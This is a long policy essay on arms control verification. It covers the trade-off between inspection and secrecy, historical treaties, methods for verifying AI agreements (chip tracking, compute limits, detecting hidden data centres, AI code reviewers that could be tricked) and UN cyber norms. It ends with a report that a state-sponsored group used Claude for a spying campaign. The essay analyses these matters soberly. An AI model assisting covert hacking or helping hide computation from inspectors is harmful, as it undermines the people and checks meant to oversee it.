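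A narrower rule would have a better chance. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Military powers should find the ban on unpredictable systems easier to accept, because a weapon that might attack its own side is of limited use. But for the same reason, armies have an incentive to avoid such weapons whatever their rivals do. They would give up more under a ban on targeting people, since killing enemy soldiers is much of what drones now do in Ukraine.

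## Checking that the other side complies

Many possible agreements on AI would be as hard to verify as a ban on autonomous weapons. In the earlier model, restraint is worthwhile only if each side is likely enough to notice cheating. Governments can raise that probability by letting each other's inspectors in, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think this is mainly because inspectors learn too much.

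### Why inspections can make a country less safe

Rivals could save the money they spend on weapons by negotiating the outcome that arming would have produced anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government can choose how visible its arming is. If it lets the other side look anywhere at any time, it can't cheat in secret, so the other side doesn't have to trust it.

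In their model, one state might arm and another might respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. If monitoring revealed only whether that state was arming, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Even if the first state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly, the rival would know at once that it was arming and be no worse off than without a deal. Both would save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasted.

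Real monitoring reveals more than that. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be noticed that it doesn't pay.
- Security: monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit it, by attacking or arming, than to keep the deal.

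Suppose a government needs a 40% chance of catching violations before it will accept a limit, but any inspection that gives it more than a 30% chance would also let it learn enough about the other side to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection will work, even though both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Rivals can avoid this trade-off if they can monitor each other well enough from outside, with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. In the model, a deal without inspections is possible only if this monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, which is greater when a state could arm quickly and when new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter far more if the other side has none.

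### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on the United States and Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the two sides in the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. But that figure covers everything the rivals spent on arms, and the trade-off can't have caused all of it.

Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so American officials doubted that they could detect a new one from outside. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used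 their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, visited Saddam's palaces and found no active weapons programmes, and the United States still invaded four months later. Those inspections were neither permanent nor complete, but removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so perhaps no inspection would have satisfied the American government.

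The interwar case is stronger because the same governments accepted some limits and refused others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty advised in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription produced trained reserves. Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had shown that close supervision could work, but Britain would not accept it at home because inspectors would have seen what the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and after inspections France might have concluded that the promise was worthless.

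The Admiralty was too confident about guns. Japan left the naval treaties at the end of 1936, and the next year it began building the battleship *Yamato* behind screens of matting. Spies could count hulls more easily than they could find out what went into them. Western navies knew Japan was building large ships, but they learned only late in the Second World War that the *Yamato* had the biggest guns of any battleship.

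During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT negotiations succeeded eight years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) needed inspectors because it covered smaller, mobile missiles. The United States at first demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same from the Soviet Union. It later proposed inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a radiation detector with a similar purpose. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

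Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to hide, and decided that their military's secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) says that these leaders had earlier feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. The trade-off can therefore ease without new technology.

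A government that doesn't want to disarm can also use secrecy as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this objection by relying on internal documents, such as the Admiralty's advice and a 1951 CIA report on what each side would learn from inspections, but they have less evidence about Soviet thinking.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Albertson (2026), in *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*, draws on experience of the negotiations to describe how the two sides checked these numbers. They exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes, carried out 18 inspections a year and met regularly to discuss complaints. Albertson says the United States still knows exactly what Russia has but can only roughly estimate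 China's forces. The claim about Russia seems overstated, since inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

In September 2025 President Putin proposed keeping the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, according to the Quincy Institute. President Trump said of the treaty in January, "If it expires, it expires". *A New Strategic Reality* (Zubenko, 2026) reports that the United States had still not responded to the proposal at the end of March. Without a return to inspections, such a deal would have relied on outside monitoring, which works well for silos and submarines but not for the number of warheads inside a missile.

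### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Compliance is hard to check because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a country can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive and grow more afterwards. Governments signed despite inadequate outside monitoring, partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, since the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones.

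The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether this was true. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

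In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. Russian teams went to sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, which made the industry worry about its commercial secrets. Russia refused to open its military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention had been possible without inspections, but the later attempt to add them faced the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

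The convention survived the discovery, and Egel and Vaynman give other examples of treaties that outlasted cheating. The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the United States stayed in that treaty and signed the INF treaty before Moscow had dealt with the violation. This patience can preserve a useful agreement, but it also weakens the threat that is supposed to deter cheating. If rivals are unlikely to retaliate fully, they need a better chance of detecting cheating than the earlier model suggests.

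### How political change can open the way

Vaynman argues in the 2026 book mentioned earlier that political upheaval can make rivals who expect cheating willing to risk an agreement with intrusive monitoring. Upheaval can also lead to agreements between states with friendlier relations. Those that had relied on informal understandings become less sure of each other and hedge by writing down rules with light monitoring, such as information exchanges. Uncertainty is greatest when a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat.

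The book tests this on a dataset of agreements between adversaries. In an earlier dissertation (2014) covering 1816 to 2007, Vaynman found that leadership changes and public unrest each made agreements more likely, after controlling for other causes. How intrusive the monitoring was depended on the two states' past relations.

Besides the INF treaty, Vaynman examines in detail the 1979 Egypt–Israel peace treaty, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. In 1977, Egypt had food riots and Israel elected the right-wing Likud party. India and Pakistan had each changed governments before they agreed at Lahore to notify each other of missile tests. The agreement was a hedge during a period of calm, and it did not stop them from fighting at Kargil a few months later. Iran elected a new president in 2013, two years before the nuclear deal.

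Upheaval is far more common than arms control, so it can only be part of the explanation. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the missile talks still failed. Gorbachev's case is also ambiguous, because a new leader who wants a deal would produce the same sequence of events as one whose intentions are unclear. The Israeli and Indian cases help separate these explanations, because Likud and India's Bharatiya Janata Party were both known as hardliners, so their rivals had little reason to expect a friendlier government. But hardliners may also find it easier to persuade their own side to accept a compromise.

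By this argument, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an AI agreement possible even if the new leaders were no friendlier. But rivals who expected cheating would still want intrusive monitoring, and AI is particularly hard to monitor.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies to AI two variables that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Inspectors need to see more when it is low. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspectors more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

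| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships: limits possible with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: hardly any limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many governments let them in. A ban on anti-satellite weapons is harder to check, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The superpowers tried and failed several times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. At one point the Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban.

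Hickey considers foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, highly integrated and their civilian and military uses fairly hard to tell apart. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence reports. This puts AI in the worst position in the table, alongside cyber weapons. Hickey finds computing power the most promising input to check, although the same computers can be used to model the climate or simulate a war.

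Governments can avoid telling the two uses apart by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a limit on military ones but might have harmed their economies too much. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements use a milder version of this idea and would monitor or cap large amounts of computing whatever its purpose.

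### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They are optimistic about tracking new chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. They also expect that inspectors could control chips in known data centres, if necessary by cutting the power. The hardest task is finding chips that a country has hidden.

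Data centres need cooling, and large cooling systems are visible from space. The table shows how quickly these signs fade as facilities get smaller. Facility size is measured in H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Number of H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
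| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government did. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on one open-source study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain untraced.

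Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing a violation requires. Four of the eight proposals limit the computing used to train a model, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips would take about eight years to reach the highest limit but only three days to reach the lowest. Even the hundred chips in a container would reach the lowest in under ten months. So a generous limit is much easier to verify than a strict one. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous model, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make verification harder.

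Verification also becomes harder when the rivals are more evenly matched. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a follower six months behind the leader normally needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes research. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of what inspectors might learn. Including that danger would probably shorten the pause that the two countries could sustain.

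*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect rogue data centres. Chips acquired before tracking began would still be a problem, because each government would have to trust the other's declaration of what it already owned.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no comparable physical trace showing whether a computation was allowed. They would need a record of what the chips had done, or some way to control the chips.

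Under a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would visit data centres and install tamper-proof cameras. Instruments would measure power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips would report what the chips were doing or allow the treaty's governing council to disable them. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Switching them off would make compliance easier to verify, but the country would lose whatever permitted work the chips were doing. Several of the proposals also include rerunning parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match.

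Each of these methods can fail the security requirement. A data centre may hold a company's models, its customers' data and military work, all of which a rival would like to see. A mechanism that can disable chips remotely is even more worrying, because a rival that gained control of it could shut down a country's data centres during a crisis. China and the United States would each distrust such a mechanism in the other's chips.

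Some researchers are trying to build an equivalent of the INF sensor, which let inspectors check one thing and revealed little else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of what goes into and out of a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. Someone would still have to work out from this evidence whether the computation was permitted. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests having an AI system review a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never see the rest. But inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

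### Releases, research and copies

Public releases are the easiest part of AI development to observe. If two countries agreed not to publish models above a certain size, each would almost certainly hear of a violation soon after it happened. But if the model was released openly, people everywhere could already have downloaded it by then, and it would be too late to undo the harm.

A limit based on what models can do would be harder to check. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use it, but a failed test may only mean that they asked in the wrong way or that the model needed further training. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), proving to another country that an AI system has certain properties involves several unsolved technical problems. Testers also need access to the model, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without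 releasing it, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Research is harder still to observe. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. The paper cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the algorithmic improvements behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls a group of chips that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers at the frontier eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

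Because the experiments leave so little trace, people may be the best source of evidence. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, and proposes paying whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological programme, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed much of what Iraq had hidden, but both came years after the cheating began. A secret project in which AI systems did most of the research would also involve fewer people who might talk.

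Copies of existing models may be impossible to account for. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a file, and smaller ones run on consumer hardware. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere. An agreement could slow the development of new models, but it couldn't reliably make a government give up the ones it already has.

Rivals could instead agree to limit how they use AI, without restricting the models themselves. A promise not to attack hospitals, for example, requires no inspection of data centres, so it largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security. But the victim would discover a violation only after being harmed, and would then have to work out who was responsible, which is often difficult with cyberattacks.

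## Rules on cyber operations that each side also wants to carry out

Most governments would give up little by promising not to attack hospitals, because few want to carry out such attacks. Other cyber operations are much harder to give up. American, Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies break into foreign networks to steal secrets, and their armed forces want a way into an enemy's power grid or ports in case of war. All three countries also depend on networks that foreigners can break into. In the earlier model, both the harm h and the gain g are large. The gain is also more certain, since a spy agency collects secrets every day while the worst harm may never happen.

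A ban on cyber weapons would be nearly impossible to verify. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye points out that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program, and that a government could quickly rebuild a stock it had destroyed. A government also can't safely show others what it is giving up, because many cyber weapons depend on a software flaw that the target could repair if it knew about it. Nye therefore thinks rules are more likely to succeed if they protect certain targets instead of banning weapons.

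### The eleven UN norms

In 1999 Russia proposed a UN treaty to ban electronic and information weapons, which in its view included propaganda. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017) reports that American officials saw the proposal as an attempt to limit American capabilities and thought nobody could verify compliance. Russia, the United States and thirteen other countries settled for a group of government experts, which first met in 2004 and achieved little for several years.

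A later group, with members from 20 countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015 on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour. These norms are expectations about proper conduct that governments widely state but are not legally bound to follow. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on member states to be guided by it (UNIDIR, *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT*, 2026).

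The best-known norm concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Another norm protects the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. Most of the other norms cover helpful conduct, such as reporting software flaws, assisting victims and not knowingly letting attackers operate from one's territory.

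The United States had proposed the infrastructure rule for peacetime, since the law of armed conflict already covers attacks on civilians in war. The norms also do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. International law has no general ban on spying, so intelligence agencies could continue to spy.

The experts appealed to shared vulnerability. CCDCOE's *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams* quotes their warning that a dramatic increase in incidents would "create risks for all States". But governments had other reasons to agree. The United States got the norms it wanted on infrastructure, while Russia and China kept the subject at the UN, where they could go on asking for a treaty. The experts avoided a dispute about online content and human rights by noting that every state had accepted the Universal Declaration of Human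 Rights, which each interprets differently.

The infrastructure norm meets the condition of common loss, because cutting off a rival's electricity in peacetime brings little benefit and could start a war. But it is weak evidence that vulnerability leads to restraint, because governments gave up something most of them had little use for, as they did with blinding lasers.

### A permanent forum, but no new limits

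The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the General Assembly then set up two competing forums, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both endorsed the existing norms in 2021. A new working group, open to all UN members, met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus on July 11, 2025.

The working group's main additions were practical. It created a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. Like the Cold War hotline, the directory requires governments to give up almost nothing. The group also planned a portal for training and technical help and discussed a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, wrote in January 2026 that the group had also agreed to create the UN's first "permanent mechanism" on international cybersecurity. Russia and its allies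 were disappointed that the final report focused much more on carrying out existing norms than on developing new ones.

The new forum, the Global Mechanism, will hold a plenary meeting every year and a review conference every five years. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would help run its two thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The first full plenary followed in July. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), which gives the Russian side's account. Kiribati wanted to "consolidate before we expand" and put the eleven norms to use.

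Much of the argument was about procedure. South Korea and Germany suggested starting the thematic groups with ransomware and critical infrastructure, which many delegations supported. China objected that picking the more popular topics would turn consensus into a kind of voting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, asked for flexibility because the groups had to design their own work before their first meeting, due on December 7, 2026.

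The consensus rule gives every major power a veto over new restrictions. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that the rule could stall the forum, but it also means that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted whatever the UN adopts. In the eleven years since the expert group's report, they have agreed on better ways to communicate with each other but no further limits on their cyber operations.

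### What counts as a breach, and who can prove it

In December 2015, five months after the experts issued their report, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. Many governments and security companies blamed Russia, which had helped to write the norms. If they were right, Russia had intentionally damaged critical infrastructure. Yet Nye observes that nobody raised the attack as a possible breach of the norms. Russia could have replied that its conflict with Ukraine was not peacetime.

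States also decide for themselves what counts as critical infrastructure. The United States includes election systems, but Russia evidently didn't treat the 2016 American election as off limits. American officials accused it of interfering by hacking.

In February 2024, American and allied agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

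The agencies did not accuse Volt Typhoon of damaging anything, and the infrastructure norm covers only damage or impairment. A government can therefore prepare to shut down another country's water supply and still claim to comply. American officials may not want the norm to forbid such preparation either. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed disruptive code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it.

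A norm against planting such code would be much more valuable, since it would stop an attack before anyone suffered, but it would also be harder to enforce. In the earlier example with g = 4, restraint fails if a rival needs more than two periods to notice cheating. If a period is a year, five years of undetected access is far too long. Even a victim that finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether it came to read files or destroy them, because both require access to the same systems.

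To enforce any of these rules, a victim has to know who attacked it. *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes how analysts at the security company FireEye identify attackers by comparing the scale of an operation, the tools, the likely motive and small traces such as language settings and working hours. They say they never find a "smoking gun", and a careful attacker could plant false clues. But attackers also make mistakes. Analysts at Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, linked one group to the Chinese army partly because its hackers had used the army's hacking infrastructure to check their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts.

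How much proof a government needs after a cyberattack depends on how it wants to respond. To retaliate, it only has to convince its own leaders, and it can do that with secret intelligence. To damage the attacker's reputation, it has to convince other countries, and publishing the evidence may show the attacker how it was caught. This is a version of the transparency–security trade-off in which the accuser is the one with secrets to protect.

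The UN has no body that rules on accusations about cyber operations. On the last day of the July 2026 plenary, Russia's delegate complained of baseless charges and accused Ukraine of attacking Russian civilian infrastructure. According to the UN transcript, Ukraine's delegate defended public attribution as a joint protest against malicious behaviour, and the chair moved on to the next item.

### The Obama–Xi agreement of 2015

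The clearest test of a cyber restriction between rivals is the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi, because the promise was specific and security companies could count the intrusions that followed. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) states that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

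The wording did not cover spying for military or political purposes, such as the theft of some 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China. It also did not cover theft by private hackers acting without the government's knowledge. Designs for navigation equipment have both military and commercial uses, so if a government stole them, an outsider would have to know how it used them to tell whether it had broken its commitment.

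FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it counted 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them in the United States. Its monthly figures include every intrusion active that month, so one that lasted several months is counted in each of them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Active intrusions peak at just over 70 a month |
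| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers for commercial spying |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin a lasting decline |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking |
| Early September 2015 | Intrusions are down to about 10 a month |
| September 25, 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| December 31, 2015 | China moves its cyber forces into a new branch of the military |
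| May 2016 | Intrusions are below five a month |

About nine-tenths of the fall therefore came before the agreement. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), FireEye vice president Daniel McWhorter concluded that the promise was feasible for China because it "had already changed direction".

The figures cover only what FireEye could see, mostly on its customers' networks, so they would also have fallen if hackers had become better at avoiding detection. But FireEye had no commercial reason to announce a fall. When it laid off about a tenth of its staff in August 2016, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had also told Congress that April that hacking from China was down.

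The decline did not last. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. A year later the NSA's Rob Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *China violating anti-hacking agreement*.

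Even American specialists disagreed about whether China had broken its promise. In early 2018 the US Trade Representative alleged that it had. Christopher Painter, the State Department's former chief cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that the Trade Representative's report did not clearly show this. CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant violations and judged that the agreement's ambiguity made violations hard to demonstrate.

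### Sanctions, army reform or mutual exposure?

The threat of sanctions best explains why China made the promise when it did. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that the US government was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to the United States. China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*. China had previously refused to distinguish commercial spying from other kinds, but it now accepted the distinction. It soon made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, which had not threatened it in the same way. Either China had come to accept the norm, or it saw little harm in repeating a promise it had already made.

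Sanctions explain the decline less convincingly, because intrusions began to fall almost a year before Obama authorised any. The indictments of May 2014 and Xi's effort to bring the army under control fit the timing better. Some of the army's hackers seem to have been moonlighting, and the 2014 indictment describes a state-owned company that hired an army unit to build a secret database of commercial intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. In his view, ending commercial hacking was no great loss to China as a whole, but it was "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". As in the earlier example, an agency profited from an operation while its country bore the harm, but here the country's leader had begun to discipline the agency.

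Trends in Chinese hacking outside the United States should help to separate these explanations, but the evidence is mixed. FireEye found a decline in the United States and 25 other countries taken together, which suggests a change inside China. Segal and Laskai say that China reduced its attacks in the United States but increased them elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia, which suggests that it was responding to American pressure.

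The return of hacking also has more than one possible explanation. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have meant to stop, and used the agreement to gain credit for moving spying from easily detected army units to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, which it had already planned to do. Or it may have lost its reason to comply when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. A threat of punishment works only if complying avoids the punishment, and by 2018 Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that it would.

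Mutual exposure explains the least about the agreement. Obama said that the American government did not spy for commercial gain, and Painter said that the United States "didn't give up anything" in the agreement. If so, China was promising to stop something that the United States was not doing to it. China's gain g from this spying was positive and the harm h that the American promise removed was close to zero, so China did not meet the condition of common loss. China was exposed to other American spying, as Edward Snowden's leaks had shown in 2013, but the agreement did not cover it.

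The case therefore shows that a restriction can come from one side's threats instead of shared vulnerability. It may have produced real restraint for a year or two, but that restraint depended on American pressure and Chinese internal politics, both of which could change without either country becoming less vulnerable.

### Nye's case for restraint without a treaty

Nye thinks analysts who look only for threats and treaties miss much of what restrains states. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* describes restraint through punishment, good defences, "entanglement" and norms. Two states are entangled when a successful attack by one on the other would also hurt the attacker. If China shut down the American power grid, for example, it would damage an economy that buys Chinese goods. The Chinese Communist Party also relies on economic growth for its legitimacy, and growth increasingly depends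 on the internet.

Nye's evidence that governments think this way comes from outside cyberspace. In 2009 the Chinese army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank replied that this would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank.

In the model, entanglement lowers g, the attacker's own gain. If g falls below zero, a state should hold back whatever its rival does, and needs no agreement, inspectors or proof of who attacked. Norms work similarly because breaking them harms the attacker's reputation, though other states must then have some idea who is responsible. Nye compares them to the norm against using nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s American commanders treated small nuclear weapons as normal, but President Eisenhower twice rejected advice to use them, partly because he feared unintended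 consequences. After decades of caution, restraint came to be expected. Nye thought in 2017 that cyber norms were still near the start of such a process.

Nye concedes that entanglement does little to restrain North Korea, which trades with few countries. It also does little against hacking that stops well short of war, because stealing emails doesn't wreck the victim's economy. Eight days before the 2016 US election, the Obama administration sent Moscow a warning over a hotline set up for serious cyber incidents. Russian activity seemed to slow, but critics said Russia had already got most of what it wanted.

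Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had worked with US Cyber Command, rejects this approach. He argues that deterrence suits conditions where attacks are rare, while cyberspace is an "offense-persistent" environment where rivals are always in contact, according to C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017). He therefore thinks states should continually disrupt their opponents' operations. Nye replied in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that such disruption reinforces deterrence by making attacks less worthwhile. He cited American operations that officials said had stopped Russian interference in the 2018 congressional elections. The two positions are closer than they sound, but Harknett is right that the norms have done little about everyday hacking.

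A more troubling objection is that restraint may fail when war seems likely. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which Jervis wrote with Jason Healey, argues that cyber operations can be a safety valve in calm periods but become dangerous in an acute crisis. They work best as a surprise, so a government that thinks war is likely anyway will be tempted to use them early. Entanglement would also be weakest at that point. If China and the United States were about to fight over Taiwan, they would already expect to lose most of their trade, and an attack on the power grid would add little to that loss. American officials think Volt Typhoon was preparing for this situation. Nye's argument may explain why no major power has shut down another's grid in peacetime, but entanglement offers much less protection when war is close, which is the most important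 case.

### What AI changes

AI has made it cheaper to find flaws in software, as Anthropic showed with Claude Mythos. This increases the net gain from hacking, but AI may also make attacks more harmful, and the effect on restraint depends on whether the gain or the harm grows faster. In the earlier example (g = 2, h = 5, δ = 0.9), cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught is at least 7.4%. If AI raises the gain, g, to 3, that minimum rises to about 17%. If AI also raises the harm, h, to 8, the minimum falls to just under 7%.

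AI may also make it harder for spy agencies to keep software flaws secret. An agency can keep a flaw secret for years if nobody else notices it, but if rivals and defenders are searching the same software with similar AI, someone is likely to find and repair it soon. That makes the UN norm on reporting flaws easier to follow, because the agency gives up less. But the agency may instead decide to use the flaw quickly, before someone repairs it, which would be particularly dangerous in a crisis.

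Faster attacks put more strain on norms because attribution is slow. FireEye's method depends partly on human habits and mistakes, such as the hours people work and the accounts they log into. An operation run mostly by AI would leave fewer of these traces and could more easily imitate another group's. But the company that supplies the AI may see what its customers are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could investigate because the hackers were using its service. It could not have seen their activity if they had run an open model on their own computers.

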